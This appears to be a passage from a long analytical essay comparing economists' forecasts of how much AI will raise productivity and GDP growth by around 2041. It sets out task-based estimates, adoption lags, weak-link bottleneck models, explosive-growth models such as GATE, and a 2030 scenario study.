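As Cunningham describes the method, Briggs and Kodnani reviewed the work activities in more than 900 occupations and assumed that AI could do the exposed ones up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. They counted a job as likely to be replaced if AI could do at least half of it, and as likely to be assisted if AI could do between 10% and 49%. In their baseline, AI replaces 7% of US workers, assists 63% and leaves 30% unaffected. They left out outdoor and physical work, so the forecast doesn't cover robots.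 They forecast a total productivity gain of about 15%.

The ten years begin only with wide adoption, so the start date matters as much as the size of the gain. Briggs and Kodnani observe that past productivity booms started about twenty years after the breakthrough, when about half of businesses had adopted the technology. If the breakthrough was ChatGPT in 2022, the boom starts in 2042, a year after a fifteen-year forecast made in 2026 would end. If it was the success of neural networks at recognising images in 2012, the boom starts in 2032 and almost all of it falls before 2041. The same forecast is consistent with either a large gain by 2041 or almost none.

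The OECD's economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) expect less. In *Miracle or Myth?*, they build on Acemoglu's approach but work industry by industry, and assume that AI cuts the cost of a task by 30%. An industry that becomes more productive also sells cheaper supplies to others, which enlarges the gain. But people spend a smaller share of their money on things that have become cheap, so industries that AI barely touches make up more of the economy and pull average productivity growth down, an effect that economists call Baumol's cost disease. Their main estimates are 0.25 to 0.6 points of extra TFP growth a year in the United States. The abstract of a later version, quoted by the blogger himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*, gives 0.3 to 0.9 points of TFP.

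Much of the remaining range in estimates comes from different assumptions about how quickly AI is adopted. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) models slow, medium and fast adoption. In these scenarios, AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, which have large finance and information industries and are likely to adopt AI widely. The gains in several other G7 countries are up to 50% smaller.

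### Why the gains come late

Factories took decades to gain much from electricity. In a nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned a line shaft, a long rotating rod that drove all the machines through belts. Machines had to stand where the shaft could reach them. The first factories to use electricity mostly replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft. The big gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, which made the assembly line possible.

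This account comes from the economic historian Paul David, whose 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer* is still the usual reference. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, quotes David's description of factory electrification as "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". David dated its effect on manufacturing productivity to the early 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened. Aghion and Bunel date it to the 1910s and describe a thirty-year lag. They count AI's lag from the 1990s, when machine learning replaced hand-written rules, so they expect the gains to begin in the next few years. Counting thirty years from ChatGPT's release would put the gains in the 2050s. Forecasters have good reason to expect a delay based on this history, but they can't use it to determine when the delay began.

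Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured adoption lags more broadly in 2010, using fifteen technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and adopted newer ones faster. The average includes many poor countries that adopted very late, so it overstates the wait in the United States. Their data also cover only when a technology arrives and how widely people use it, so a factory with an electric motor on its old line shaft would already count as using electricity.

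Official statistics can make the delay look longer than it is. A firm that adopts AI has to retrain staff, clean up its data and redesign its procedures. These are investments, but statisticians mostly count them as ordinary costs. Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces 100 units a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning how the firm works. Output falls to 90 units and measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the firm has built something valuable. The next year all 100 employees work in production, and the new methods raise output to 115. Measured productivity jumps by 28%, which overstates the improvement because the first year's figure left out the investment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this dip and later rise the productivity J-curve. In *AI and Growth*, a Kent Clark Center poll of American and European economists, Syverson predicted the same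 pattern for AI.

The J-curve can explain only a limited shortfall in measured productivity growth, because measured growth falls below true growth only while uncounted investment is rising as a share of the economy. For measured growth to be half a point too low every year for five years, that investment would have to rise by about 2.5% of GDP. Spending on retraining and redesign could rise that much for a major technology, but the increase would be large, and an economist who blames weak productivity figures on the J-curve should be able to point to it.

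Brynjolfsson thinks the United States is now leaving the investment phase. Fortune reports his estimate that US productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average annual growth of the past decade. The estimate relies partly on a revision that cut the number of jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000 while the economy kept growing. Productivity often jumps for a year for reasons unrelated to technology, and by the third quarter of 2026 annual growth had slowed to 2.1%.

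### Weak links

Delayed adoption is one reason to expect moderate growth, but Jones gives another that would apply even if every firm adopted AI tomorrow. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he compares the economy to a chain, which is limited by its weakest link. One of his examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, however good its other parts were. Similarly, people now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute.

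How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose an insurer spends half its money on inspecting damage and half on paperwork, and AI makes the paperwork free and unlimited. If the elasticity is zero, every claim needs one inspection and one set of papers, so the insurer can't settle more claims without more inspections. If it is one or more, unlimited paperwork could make up for almost any shortage of inspectors, and output would have no limit. Between zero and one, extra paperwork helps, for instance by letting the insurer settle simple claims from photographs, but output still has a limit.

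Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a formula for this. If tasks that make up a share *s* of GDP become free and unlimited, and the elasticity is σ, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

With an elasticity of one half, the exponent is 1 and the result is 1/(1 − *s*). Making half of the economy's work free then only doubles output, and making 30% free multiplies it by 1.43. The table spreads these gains over fifteen years.

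| Share of GDP that becomes free | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times (0.1% a year) | 1.02 times (0.1%) | 1.06 times (0.4%) |
| 30% | 1.17 times (1.0%) | 1.43 times (2.4%) | 2.9 times (7.4%) |
| 50% | 1.35 times (2.0%) | 2 times (4.7%) | 8 times (14.9%) |

These yearly rates come on top of growth from other causes. The first row is about the size of the software industry, so even free and perfect software would make Americans only about 2% richer at an elasticity of one half. Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3. At that value, they calculate that output would rise by only 18% if AI did all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, at no cost. Over fifteen years that is about 1.1 percentage points a year, close to what Aghion and Bunel expect from a comparison with electricity, even though the assumption about AI is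 far more generous than anything in Aghion and Bunel's calculation.

This view depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which nobody can observe directly. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, since firms can also respond by moving tasks from workers to machines. They also note that the share of national income earned by computers has fallen from about 4.3% in 2000 to 3.0%, even though computers are widely used. An elasticity below one would explain this decline, because the price of computing would fall faster than its use grows. Both pieces of evidence come from machines that did a limited set of things, and AI may be easier to substitute for other work.

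The formula also holds the output of all the other tasks fixed, as if the people whose work AI had taken over did nothing afterwards. If all of them moved to the remaining tasks, and were as good at them as the people already there, the exponent would become 1/(1 − σ). Making half of the work free at an elasticity of one half would then quadruple output instead of doubling it, which is growth of 9.7% a year over fifteen years. This is too optimistic, because an accountant can't become an electrician overnight, and electricians also need tools and buildings. But it means that output could more than double, and that growth in an economy with powerful AI would depend in large part on retraining.

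Jones and Tonetti also run two year-by-year simulations of the future, in which automation speeds up research, which in turn speeds up automation. They estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, while growth stayed steady. In the first simulation, AI continues this pattern and growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, puts the model's gain in output by 2040 at 4%. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth approaches 10% by 2040 in the March paper and 13% in the slides for Jones's May 2026 talk. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes, so their model supports moderate growth only if AI stays fairly close to the historical pattern.

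The evidence for the historical estimates is weak. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate, decade by decade, which ones machines had taken over. They found that machines in American business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. When they halved ChatGPT's estimate of the speed of automation, that minimum fell to 0.1 points. The simulation of slow growth uses the higher figure, so it depends on ChatGPT's description of how offices and factories worked in the 1950s.

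### Will AI spread faster than electricity did?

The history of the electric motor may be a bad guide to AI. Aghion (2024) notes in *Economic Impacts of AI* that ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, while Netflix took two and a half years. Electricity needed power stations, cables and eventually new factories, but an office worker can start using a chatbot over an existing Internet connection. Unlike the electric motor, AI can also help with its own adoption. An AI agent can write the software that connects a firm's old databases, draft the new procedures and teach the staff to follow them.

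The usual reply is that businesses can sign up for a tool without reorganising around it. In a 2025 McKinsey survey cited by the Kent Clark Center, 88% of respondents said their organisations used AI regularly in at least one part of the business, but only about a third said they had begun to spread it across the company. Liability rules and regulatory approval also take time, however capable the AI is. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which finished a desert race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in 2005 but still make only a small share of trips more than twenty years later.

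Both sides are probably right about different parts of the economy. The thirty-year lag looks much too long for office work, where the equipment is already in place and AI can do part of the reorganising. It looks more reasonable for hospitals, construction and other work that involves physical equipment or regulators. Faster adoption alone doesn't make the total gain larger. If the same gain arrives in five years instead of ten, it adds about twice as much to growth each year for half as long. For the total gain to be much larger, AI would have to do much more of the economy's work or speed up research.

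Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that AI will do the first of these soon. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. Their examples of tasks that will stay human for decades include rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI and robots to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. Limits such as energy would remain, but human labour would no longer be the weak link, and world growth could reach at least 30% a year by 2040. The argument relies heavily on robots, whose hardware Bayesian Investor considers an ordinary engineering problem. If capable robots take fifteen years longer than expected, human labour will still be limiting growth in 2041.

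## The view that growth could reach double digits

Some economists and many people in the AI industry think that AI could push growth above 10% a year, and a few think it could reach 30%. They agree with Charles Jones that human labour limits growth today, but they expect machines to replace it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that growth could reach about 10 to 15% a year. Moll and Imas, who collect several such forecasts, reject them but accept the underlying economic theory. The dispute is mostly about whether and when the theory's assumptions will hold.

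### Why labour limits growth

Economists call capital accumulable because an economy can turn part of its output into more machines, buildings and computers. Labour is not accumulable, because people don't decide how many children to have based on how many workers the economy needs, and a child takes about twenty years to become a worker.

This difference limits what investment can achieve. In the usual textbook model, labour accounts for about 70% of income. If a country doubles its machines and buildings without adding workers, output rises by only about 23%, because there are too few people to run the extra machines. Doubling the capital again costs twice as much and adds only another 23%. Eventually the country's savings only cover the replacement of what wears out, and growth has to come from better technology or a larger workforce.

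If AI systems and robots could do everything that workers do, investment would increase the supply of labour as well as capital. A country that doubled its stock of machines would double its output and could reinvest the larger output in more machines. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that electricity and computers are therefore poor guides to AI, because they made workers more productive but left labour as the scarce input. Moll and Imas agree that nothing in growth theory keeps growth below 10%. They show that a slightly extended version of the model they teach undergraduates produces a growth explosion with ordinary-looking parameter values.

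### A model with numbers

Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model has no technological progress. The economy invests a fifth of its output in AI workers and ordinary capital. To price an AI worker, they use an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and assume that software will use hardware as efficiently as the brain does. At 2023 prices, enough hardware to match one brain cost about $15,000. With these figures, output grows by 30% a year.

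Rearranging their condition for 30% growth gives a formula for other cases, where *s* is the share of output saved and *c* is the cost of an AI worker in dollars:

growth = 0.3 × *s* × (150,000 / *c*)^0.7

| Case | Cost of an AI worker | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Main case, saving 20% | $15,000 | 30% |
| Saving falls to 10% | $15,000 | 15% |
| Every AI worker also needs a $100,000 robot | $115,000 | 7% |
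| Matching the brain takes ten times the computing | $150,000 | 6% |
| Hardware becomes 16 times cheaper | $940 | 210% |

Erdil and Besiroglu raise most of these possibilities. The higher computing requirement is at the upper end of the estimates they cite, and $100,000 is roughly the price of an industrial welding robot. Hardware prices were halving every two and a half years, a rate that would cut them to one-sixteenth in ten years. Nobody forecasts growth of 210%, which the formula produces because it assumes the economy can build AI workers as fast as it can pay for them. The formula also ignores wear and tear. If the hardware and other capital lost 30% of their value each year, the economy would have to save about 40% of its output to keep growing by 30%.

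The main case also depends on AI workers needing very little equipment. The United States has about $420,000 of capital for each worker. Because the model's AI workers are so cheap, the economy builds many of them and gives each about $6,400 of other capital. That may be enough for a system that drafts contracts, but not for one that runs a farm or a power station. If each AI worker needed as much equipment as an American worker has, the same investment would produce growth of well under 10% a year.

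In a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, the same automation leads to annual growth of either 11.7% or 2.2%, depending on how the saving rate responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%*.

Another objection is that a larger AI workforce may raise output without making people much richer, just as doubling the world's population might. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that if the average person could live as the richest people do now, world output would rise enormously without any new technology. They concede that explosive growth would be much harder to achieve if AI could not speed up research.

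### When machines also do research

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Trammell and Korinek distinguish two effects. If machines can do all the work of production, including building more machines, growth rises to a much higher rate. If they also do all the research, the growth rate keeps rising.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains the acceleration with a loop in which better ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop held for most of history. It broke in the late nineteenth century, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose, and growth settled at a steady rate. If AI systems could do research as well as people, the loop would resume, because more output would pay for more AI systems to do research. Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making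 foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know whether economics gave a good reason to dismiss a colleague's estimate of an 80% chance, by 2100, of AI that drives growth of 20 to 30% a year. Davidson concluded that economics gave no good reason to dismiss it.

Erdil and Besiroglu quantify this loop. If machines do all the production and research, doubling the number of machines doubles output at the existing level of technology. Research effort doubles too, but new ideas are getting harder to find, so technology eventually improves by only about 25%, judging by a study of American productivity by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Output is then 2.5 times its original level, enough to buy more than twice as many machines as before. Each doubling of output takes about a fifth less time than the one before.

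Growth can accelerate with lower returns than that. If doubling the machines raised output by only 60%, because land or energy ran short, the 25% gain in technology would still bring the total increase to 100%. Any figure above 60% would therefore make growth accelerate. Charles Jones, whose work on weak links supports the moderate forecasts, reaches a similar result for this extreme case. *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction*, published by the American think tank AEI, quotes his finding that replacing all labour with capital, in research as well as production, gives increasing returns.

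Taken literally, these models predict infinite output by a particular date, which Davidson lists among the objections to them. Some resource would run short before then. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the physical limits are far away. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries roughly a thousand times the energy people use, and towns and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. If land allows output to grow a hundredfold, an economy growing by 30% a year would take about eighteen years to reach that limit. But the stock of power stations, mines and factories would also have to grow at that pace. The best precedent Erdil and Besiroglu give for fast construction is China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and peaked at about 15%, half the rate explosive growth needs.

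Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, argues that we can't tell from theory alone how full automation would affect GDP growth once new goods are introduced. The world could change very quickly while official statistics showed a smaller change.

### How likely and how soon

Davidson calls explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". Erdil and Besiroglu report that he tentatively gave it a 30% chance, assuming that sufficiently advanced AI arrives. In their introduction, they put the odds at about even that widespread automation and the resulting explosive growth will both happen by 2100. In their conclusion, they give the same odds for explosive growth but assume that AI can already do most or all human work. Both estimates can be right only if such AI is almost certain to arrive this century. Their arguments support the second.

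Erdil and Besiroglu judge nine objections, including regulation, scarce resources and slow automation, and call each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Those judgments are consistent with even odds of explosive growth, because small risks add up. For example, if five objections each had an independent 15% chance of being decisive, the chance of explosive growth would be only 44%. They think the objections are linked, since AI that could get around one bottleneck could probably get around others, so the total risk is lower than this calculation suggests.

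Besiroglu was more confident in a debate with the economist Matt Clancy, published in Asterisk magazine as *The Great Inflection?*. He put the chance of explosive growth after broad automation at 65%, while Clancy put it at 10 to 20%. Clancy mainly worried that a model's simplifications may mislead when economists apply it far outside the conditions it was built for. This objection applies to every model in this section, since no economy has run without human labour.

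Most of these probabilities run to 2100, so they are of little use for forecasting growth by 2041. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, comes closer to a fifteen-year forecast. It ranks tasks by complexity and models AI handling harder ones as it improves. Korinek describes the results in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). In the baseline scenario, task complexity has an upper limit, and AI reaches it within twenty years, which would be 2044 counting from 2024. Growth rises to 18% in this scenario. In a more aggressive one, AI automates everything within five years. These timings match the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave for the arrival of human-level AI, so the model shows what would happen if he were right, but it isn't evidence that he is.

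Slow automation would also push most of the growth towards the end. If AI took over 1% of today's tasks every year, the early tasks would add little because the remaining human work would still hold output back, and most of the gain would come when the last few tasks were automated and the final bottlenecks removed. Erdil and Besiroglu think the slowest plausible path from the first noticeable economic effects to full automation takes 30 to 40 years. On that path, growth could still look ordinary in 2041.

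People at AI companies tend to expect faster change. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised readers to start "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s" in a post that Elon Musk endorsed. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100% a year, though Douglas didn't specify how long each doubling would take. One doubling over ten years would require growth of about 7% a year. Douglas and Musk both have a commercial interest in high expectations. Musk's short-term guesses are much lower. In September 2026 he guessed that US growth would be about 4% in 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026). Twelve days later he put it above 3.3%, according to the same site's *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026).

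### The GATE model

The most detailed model of very fast growth is Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. It has three parts. The first calculates how capable AI becomes from investment in computing power and better algorithms. The second converts that capability into the share of tasks AI can do. The third is a model of the whole economy that determines how much is invested, with added costs for expanding too quickly. More investment makes AI more capable, which automates more work, raises output and funds further investment.

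Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the model can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. For growth to pass 30%, AI must be able to do roughly 50 to 70% of tasks. They had expected bottlenecks to hold growth back for longer.

Jones and Tonetti's weak-links formula gives a far smaller gain than GATE at the same level of automation. The table compares the gains when automated work becomes free and unlimited, and its yearly rates spread each gain over fifteen years. In Jones and Tonetti's preferred version, the elasticity of substitution is 0.3 and displaced workers add nothing elsewhere. In GATE, the default value corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, and displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks.

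| Share of work automated | Jones and Tonetti's assumptions | GATE's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.17 times (1.0% a year) | 2.5 times (6.2%) |
| 50% | 1.35 times (2.0%) | 5.8 times (12.4%) |
| 90% | 2.7 times (6.8%) | about 345 times (48%) |

Automated work isn't unlimited in GATE, so the last column is only a rough guide to its results. But the table explains much of the disagreement, and the rest comes from how fast automation arrives. A 2.5-fold gain works out to 6.2% a year over fifteen years but about 20% a year over five. In GATE, most of the automation arrives within a few years, while Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation spreads it over many decades.

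GATE's short-run results are already proving wrong. Its default settings give growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, doubts its 30% figure for the next ten years. The model puts the best level of AI investment in 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The five largest American technology firms made $380 billion of capital investments in total that year, according to Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*.

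Epoch AI added three optional assumptions to lower the model's forecasts: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks. Predicted investment falls only to about 15% of world output, so the assumptions don't explain why actual spending is so much lower. Potlogea and Ho suggest several possible reasons, including expected regulation and the cost of robots, but say they can't identify the main one.

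The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE, points out that the people who control AI investment ignore its benefits and harms to others, such as political instability among the harms. Actual investment may therefore differ a lot from what would be best for society. Some AI researchers instead think the model is too cautious because it leaves out total factor productivity growth and AI systems that rapidly improve their own software. Potlogea and Ho conclude that people should be confident neither that explosive growth will happen nor that it won't. The investment gap is a stronger reason for doubt than they allow, because the model's early growth depends on spending that did not happen. The model is therefore better evidence of what an economy fully committed to AI could do than of what the actual economy will do by 2041.

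### Five assumptions

Moll and Imas write that they are "extremely bullish on AI" and that an explosion in its capabilities is already under way. They expect it to affect GDP only after long delays, which is why their baseline for the next ten to fifteen years is 4 to 5% a year. Moll has also bet against much faster growth. In their view, double-digit growth needs all of the following to be true:

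- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- Technology advances explosively because AI automates research.

Speed is the most important assumption for a forecast to 2041. Erdil and Besiroglu's slowest path takes decades, and Korinek and Suh's 18% growth depends on full automation within twenty years. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* adds that if the feedback loop is only just strong enough to cause an explosion, the effect may take many decades to appear in the economy. It also argues that fast enough automation can overcome weak links.

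The assumption about spending draws on an argument that the economist Benjamin Jones made against Davidson. In his review, *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, he notes that a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours in 2018. Farming once made up about half of American GDP, but its productivity made food cheap, and it now makes up only a couple of percent. Jones expects Baumol's cost disease to similarly shrink the GDP share of whatever AI makes cheap. In his example, self-driving cars replace the driver but don't get anybody across town faster, and adding more may make the traffic worse. He set out the theory with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which shows how bottlenecks can keep growth steady even when machines do nearly everything.

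Davidson and Benjamin Jones each estimated how large the gain would be before such bottlenecks limited it. Benjamin Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson calculated that it would quadruple. He used an elasticity of two thirds, whereas an elasticity of about 0.37 in the same formula gives Benjamin Jones's 50%. So they disagree mostly about the elasticity, and the evidence that Jones and Tonetti cite favours a value closer to Benjamin Jones's.

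Some work may also stay human because buyers prefer it that way. Computers play chess better than any person, yet people still pay to watch human champions. Erdil and Besiroglu think that 5 to 10% of today's tasks might stay human for this reason. Even if the share were 25%, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks only a third, they calculate that output could rise eightfold, or 15% a year over fifteen years. This is a good argument that a taste for human service would not stop fast growth by itself. But it assumes that by the end of the period machines can do all the other work almost without limit, including building houses and repairing roads.

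The simplest models assume that the economy saves a fixed share of its income and always sells what it makes. But if wages fall, workers may have less to spend, and firms that doubt they can sell more will not build more factories. GATE's unrealised $25 trillion shows how far actual investment can fall short of what a model recommends. AI's owners, or governments that tax them, could spend enough to replace what workers no longer buy, but these models do not include those decisions.

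Cyberattacks seem the weakest of the five reasons for doubt. A single large attack would lower output once, after which growth could resume. To cut growth from 12% to 8%, the share of output lost to attacks would have to rise by about four percentage points every year.

Benjamin Jones's objections to automated research are more specific. Science needs experiments as well as theories, and experiments take time. If an AI system needed a larger particle collider to test its ideas, the results would take years. Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model reaches 30% growth without any technological progress, so double-digit growth doesn't strictly require automated research. But the model gives much lower growth if AI workers need robots or normal amounts of equipment, and faster research then becomes important again.

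Moll and Imas's five conditions must all be met, which makes double-digit growth look improbable. If each had an independent 60% chance, all five would hold about 8% of the time. But the conditions are probably linked, for the same reason that Erdil and Besiroglu's nine objections are. AI that could automate the whole economy quickly would probably also speed up research and make investors more willing to spend. Moll and Imas don't give probabilities, so their list is more useful for identifying what could prevent such growth than for estimating how likely those obstacles are.

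### Politics and the meaning of 30%

Benjamin Jones doubts that governments would allow such rapid change. Airlines don't want their planes to become worthless, and pilots feel the same about their skills. Doctors, lawyers and public-sector unions would also resist replacement. Most people live in countries that don't make full use of existing technology, partly because of how those countries are governed.

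Davidson accepts that politics could delay growth significantly but doubts that it could prevent it permanently. If one region allowed AI and robots to automate its economy, others would copy it or become a small part of the world economy. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled machines, plans and workers out of the country for decades, and Britain repealed the bans in the 1840s. These replies are much stronger for 2100 than for 2041, because the British bans took about sixty years to fail, and a delay of even ten years would remove most of the effect from a fifteen-year forecast.

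Jones also notes that 30% growth for 25 years would make people about 700 times richer, which Jones rounds to 1,000, whereas American income today is only about 100 times what a person needs to survive. Davidson answers that some people already consume more than $1 million of goods and services a year, while world output is about $10,000 a person. Bringing everyone up to that level would raise output a hundredfold, which would take about 18 years at 30% growth, and he thinks it would not need much new infrastructure. This underestimates the difficulty, because the rich spend much of their money on well-placed land and other people's time. AI can't make more of that land, and it could replace those people only with very capable robots.

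Their views were closer by the end of the exchange. Jones still found sustained growth of 30% very hard to believe, but said a limited period, such as a decade, was more plausible. Davidson agreed that 30% growth becomes less plausible the longer it lasts, but suggested it could last longer if GDP also counted what AI systems and robots consume for themselves.

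## The view that scenarios should replace a single forecast

Because of the gap between forecasts like Acemoglu's and Epoch AI's, some economists and planners conclude that no single number is worth planning around. They would rather work out several possible futures in detail and prepare for each. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, 16 of them Nobel laureates, signed a short statement called "We Must Act Now". Anton Korinek, one of its organisers, said "We are driving in the fog" (Lichtenberg, 2026).

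Defence planners already prepare for scenarios that are plausible, would matter a great deal and need preparation. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give the example of a conflict over Taiwan, which needs thorough planning even if people think it unlikely, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report on when human-level AI might arrive. They want governments to treat AI similarly, because people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions about it. More forecasting may not settle the matter before governments have to act.

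*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the US economy. It uses one model to calculate a modest, a substantial and an extreme future for 2030. Its authors come from different camps and include Korinek, who co-wrote the scenario in which growth reaches 18%, and Charles Jones, who developed the weak-links argument for moderate growth. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September 2026.

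### How the model gets from AI to GDP

The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers hold management, professional, sales and office jobs and make up 62% of employment. AI can take over or assist with their tasks. Everyone else, such as electricians and builders, does work that AI doesn't directly affect.

The model estimates AI's effect on productivity by Acemoglu's method, with larger inputs. In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30% of people's work, and firms use it for that work 40% of the time. The gain is 0.45 in logarithms, which makes the work about 57% more productive. Labour accounts for 60% of the economy's costs, so the rise in TFP is roughly

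0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%

Because Hulten's theorem is only approximate for large changes, Korinek and colleagues solve the model exactly for their published results.

GDP rises by more than TFP because automation increases the demand for capital. When AI takes over a task, the firm pays for computers instead of a worker. Under the paper's assumptions, the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the price of renting it. In the substantial scenario, the country has 13.8% more capital and 8.3% more GDP than it would without AI. Higher TFP accounts for about three percentage points of the GDP gain, and the additional capital accounts for most of the rest.

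Switching a task from workers to AI also lowers the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. All the wages the firm used to pay for the task go to the owners of capital, even if the AI is only slightly cheaper than the worker. Two effects reduce this fall. AI may create new tasks for people, and the work people still do takes a larger share of spending because it has become the bottleneck.

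Unemployment depends on how quickly wages and workers adjust. As AI spreads, firms need fewer cognitive workers at the going wage. The authors assume that each year cognitive pay closes half the gap to the level that would keep everyone employed, so firms lay people off in the meantime. They then look for work, mostly outside their old occupations, where employers are less likely to hire them.

The results depend heavily on how quickly wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive workers' wages adjusted instantly, they would end up 42% lower than without AI, and only 2.6% of these workers would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, they would hold up, but unemployment among cognitive workers would reach 24%.

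Unlike the models of explosive growth, this model attributes very little growth to faster research. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. In the model, research takes decades to yield benefits, and new discoveries don't make AI better. Each scenario instead assumes how much AI improves, including any improvement AI makes to itself. The authors think the model probably understates the effect of research.

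### The three scenarios

Every scenario starts from the same estimate that, in mid-2026, AI could affect 14% of the work people do and firms used it for a tenth of that. AI therefore did or assisted with about 1.4% of all work. By the start of 2030, that share rises about threefold in the modest scenario, ninefold in the substantial one and twentyfold in the extreme one.

| Setting for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
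|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often firms use AI for that work | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of people's work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity on that work, compared with no AI | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
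| Effectiveness of a job search outside one's own group, compared with inside it | 17% | 8% | 4% |

The 17% comes from data on how often unemployed Americans moved between the two groups in the 2010s. The lower values are guesses about how much harder moving would become if many people tried it at once.

| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
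| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive workers' wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
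| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth, and the total gain by 2030 equals about ten extra months of ordinary growth. In the substantial scenario, growth exceeds the 4.7% that the United States reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom.

In the extreme scenario, the economy grows by 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Workers as a whole still earn about as much as they would without AI, because their share of income falls from 60% to 45% but the economy is a third larger. Cognitive workers together lose 31% of their pay, and other workers together gain nearly that much money. All the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

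The 15% growth rate can't be assumed to last until 2041, because it reflects a transition in which AI's share of people's work rises from 1.4% to 30% in three and a half years. AI in the model can never affect more than the 62% of work that is cognitive, so growth would slow as AI approached that limit. Faster growth after that would have to come from something outside the model, such as capable robots.

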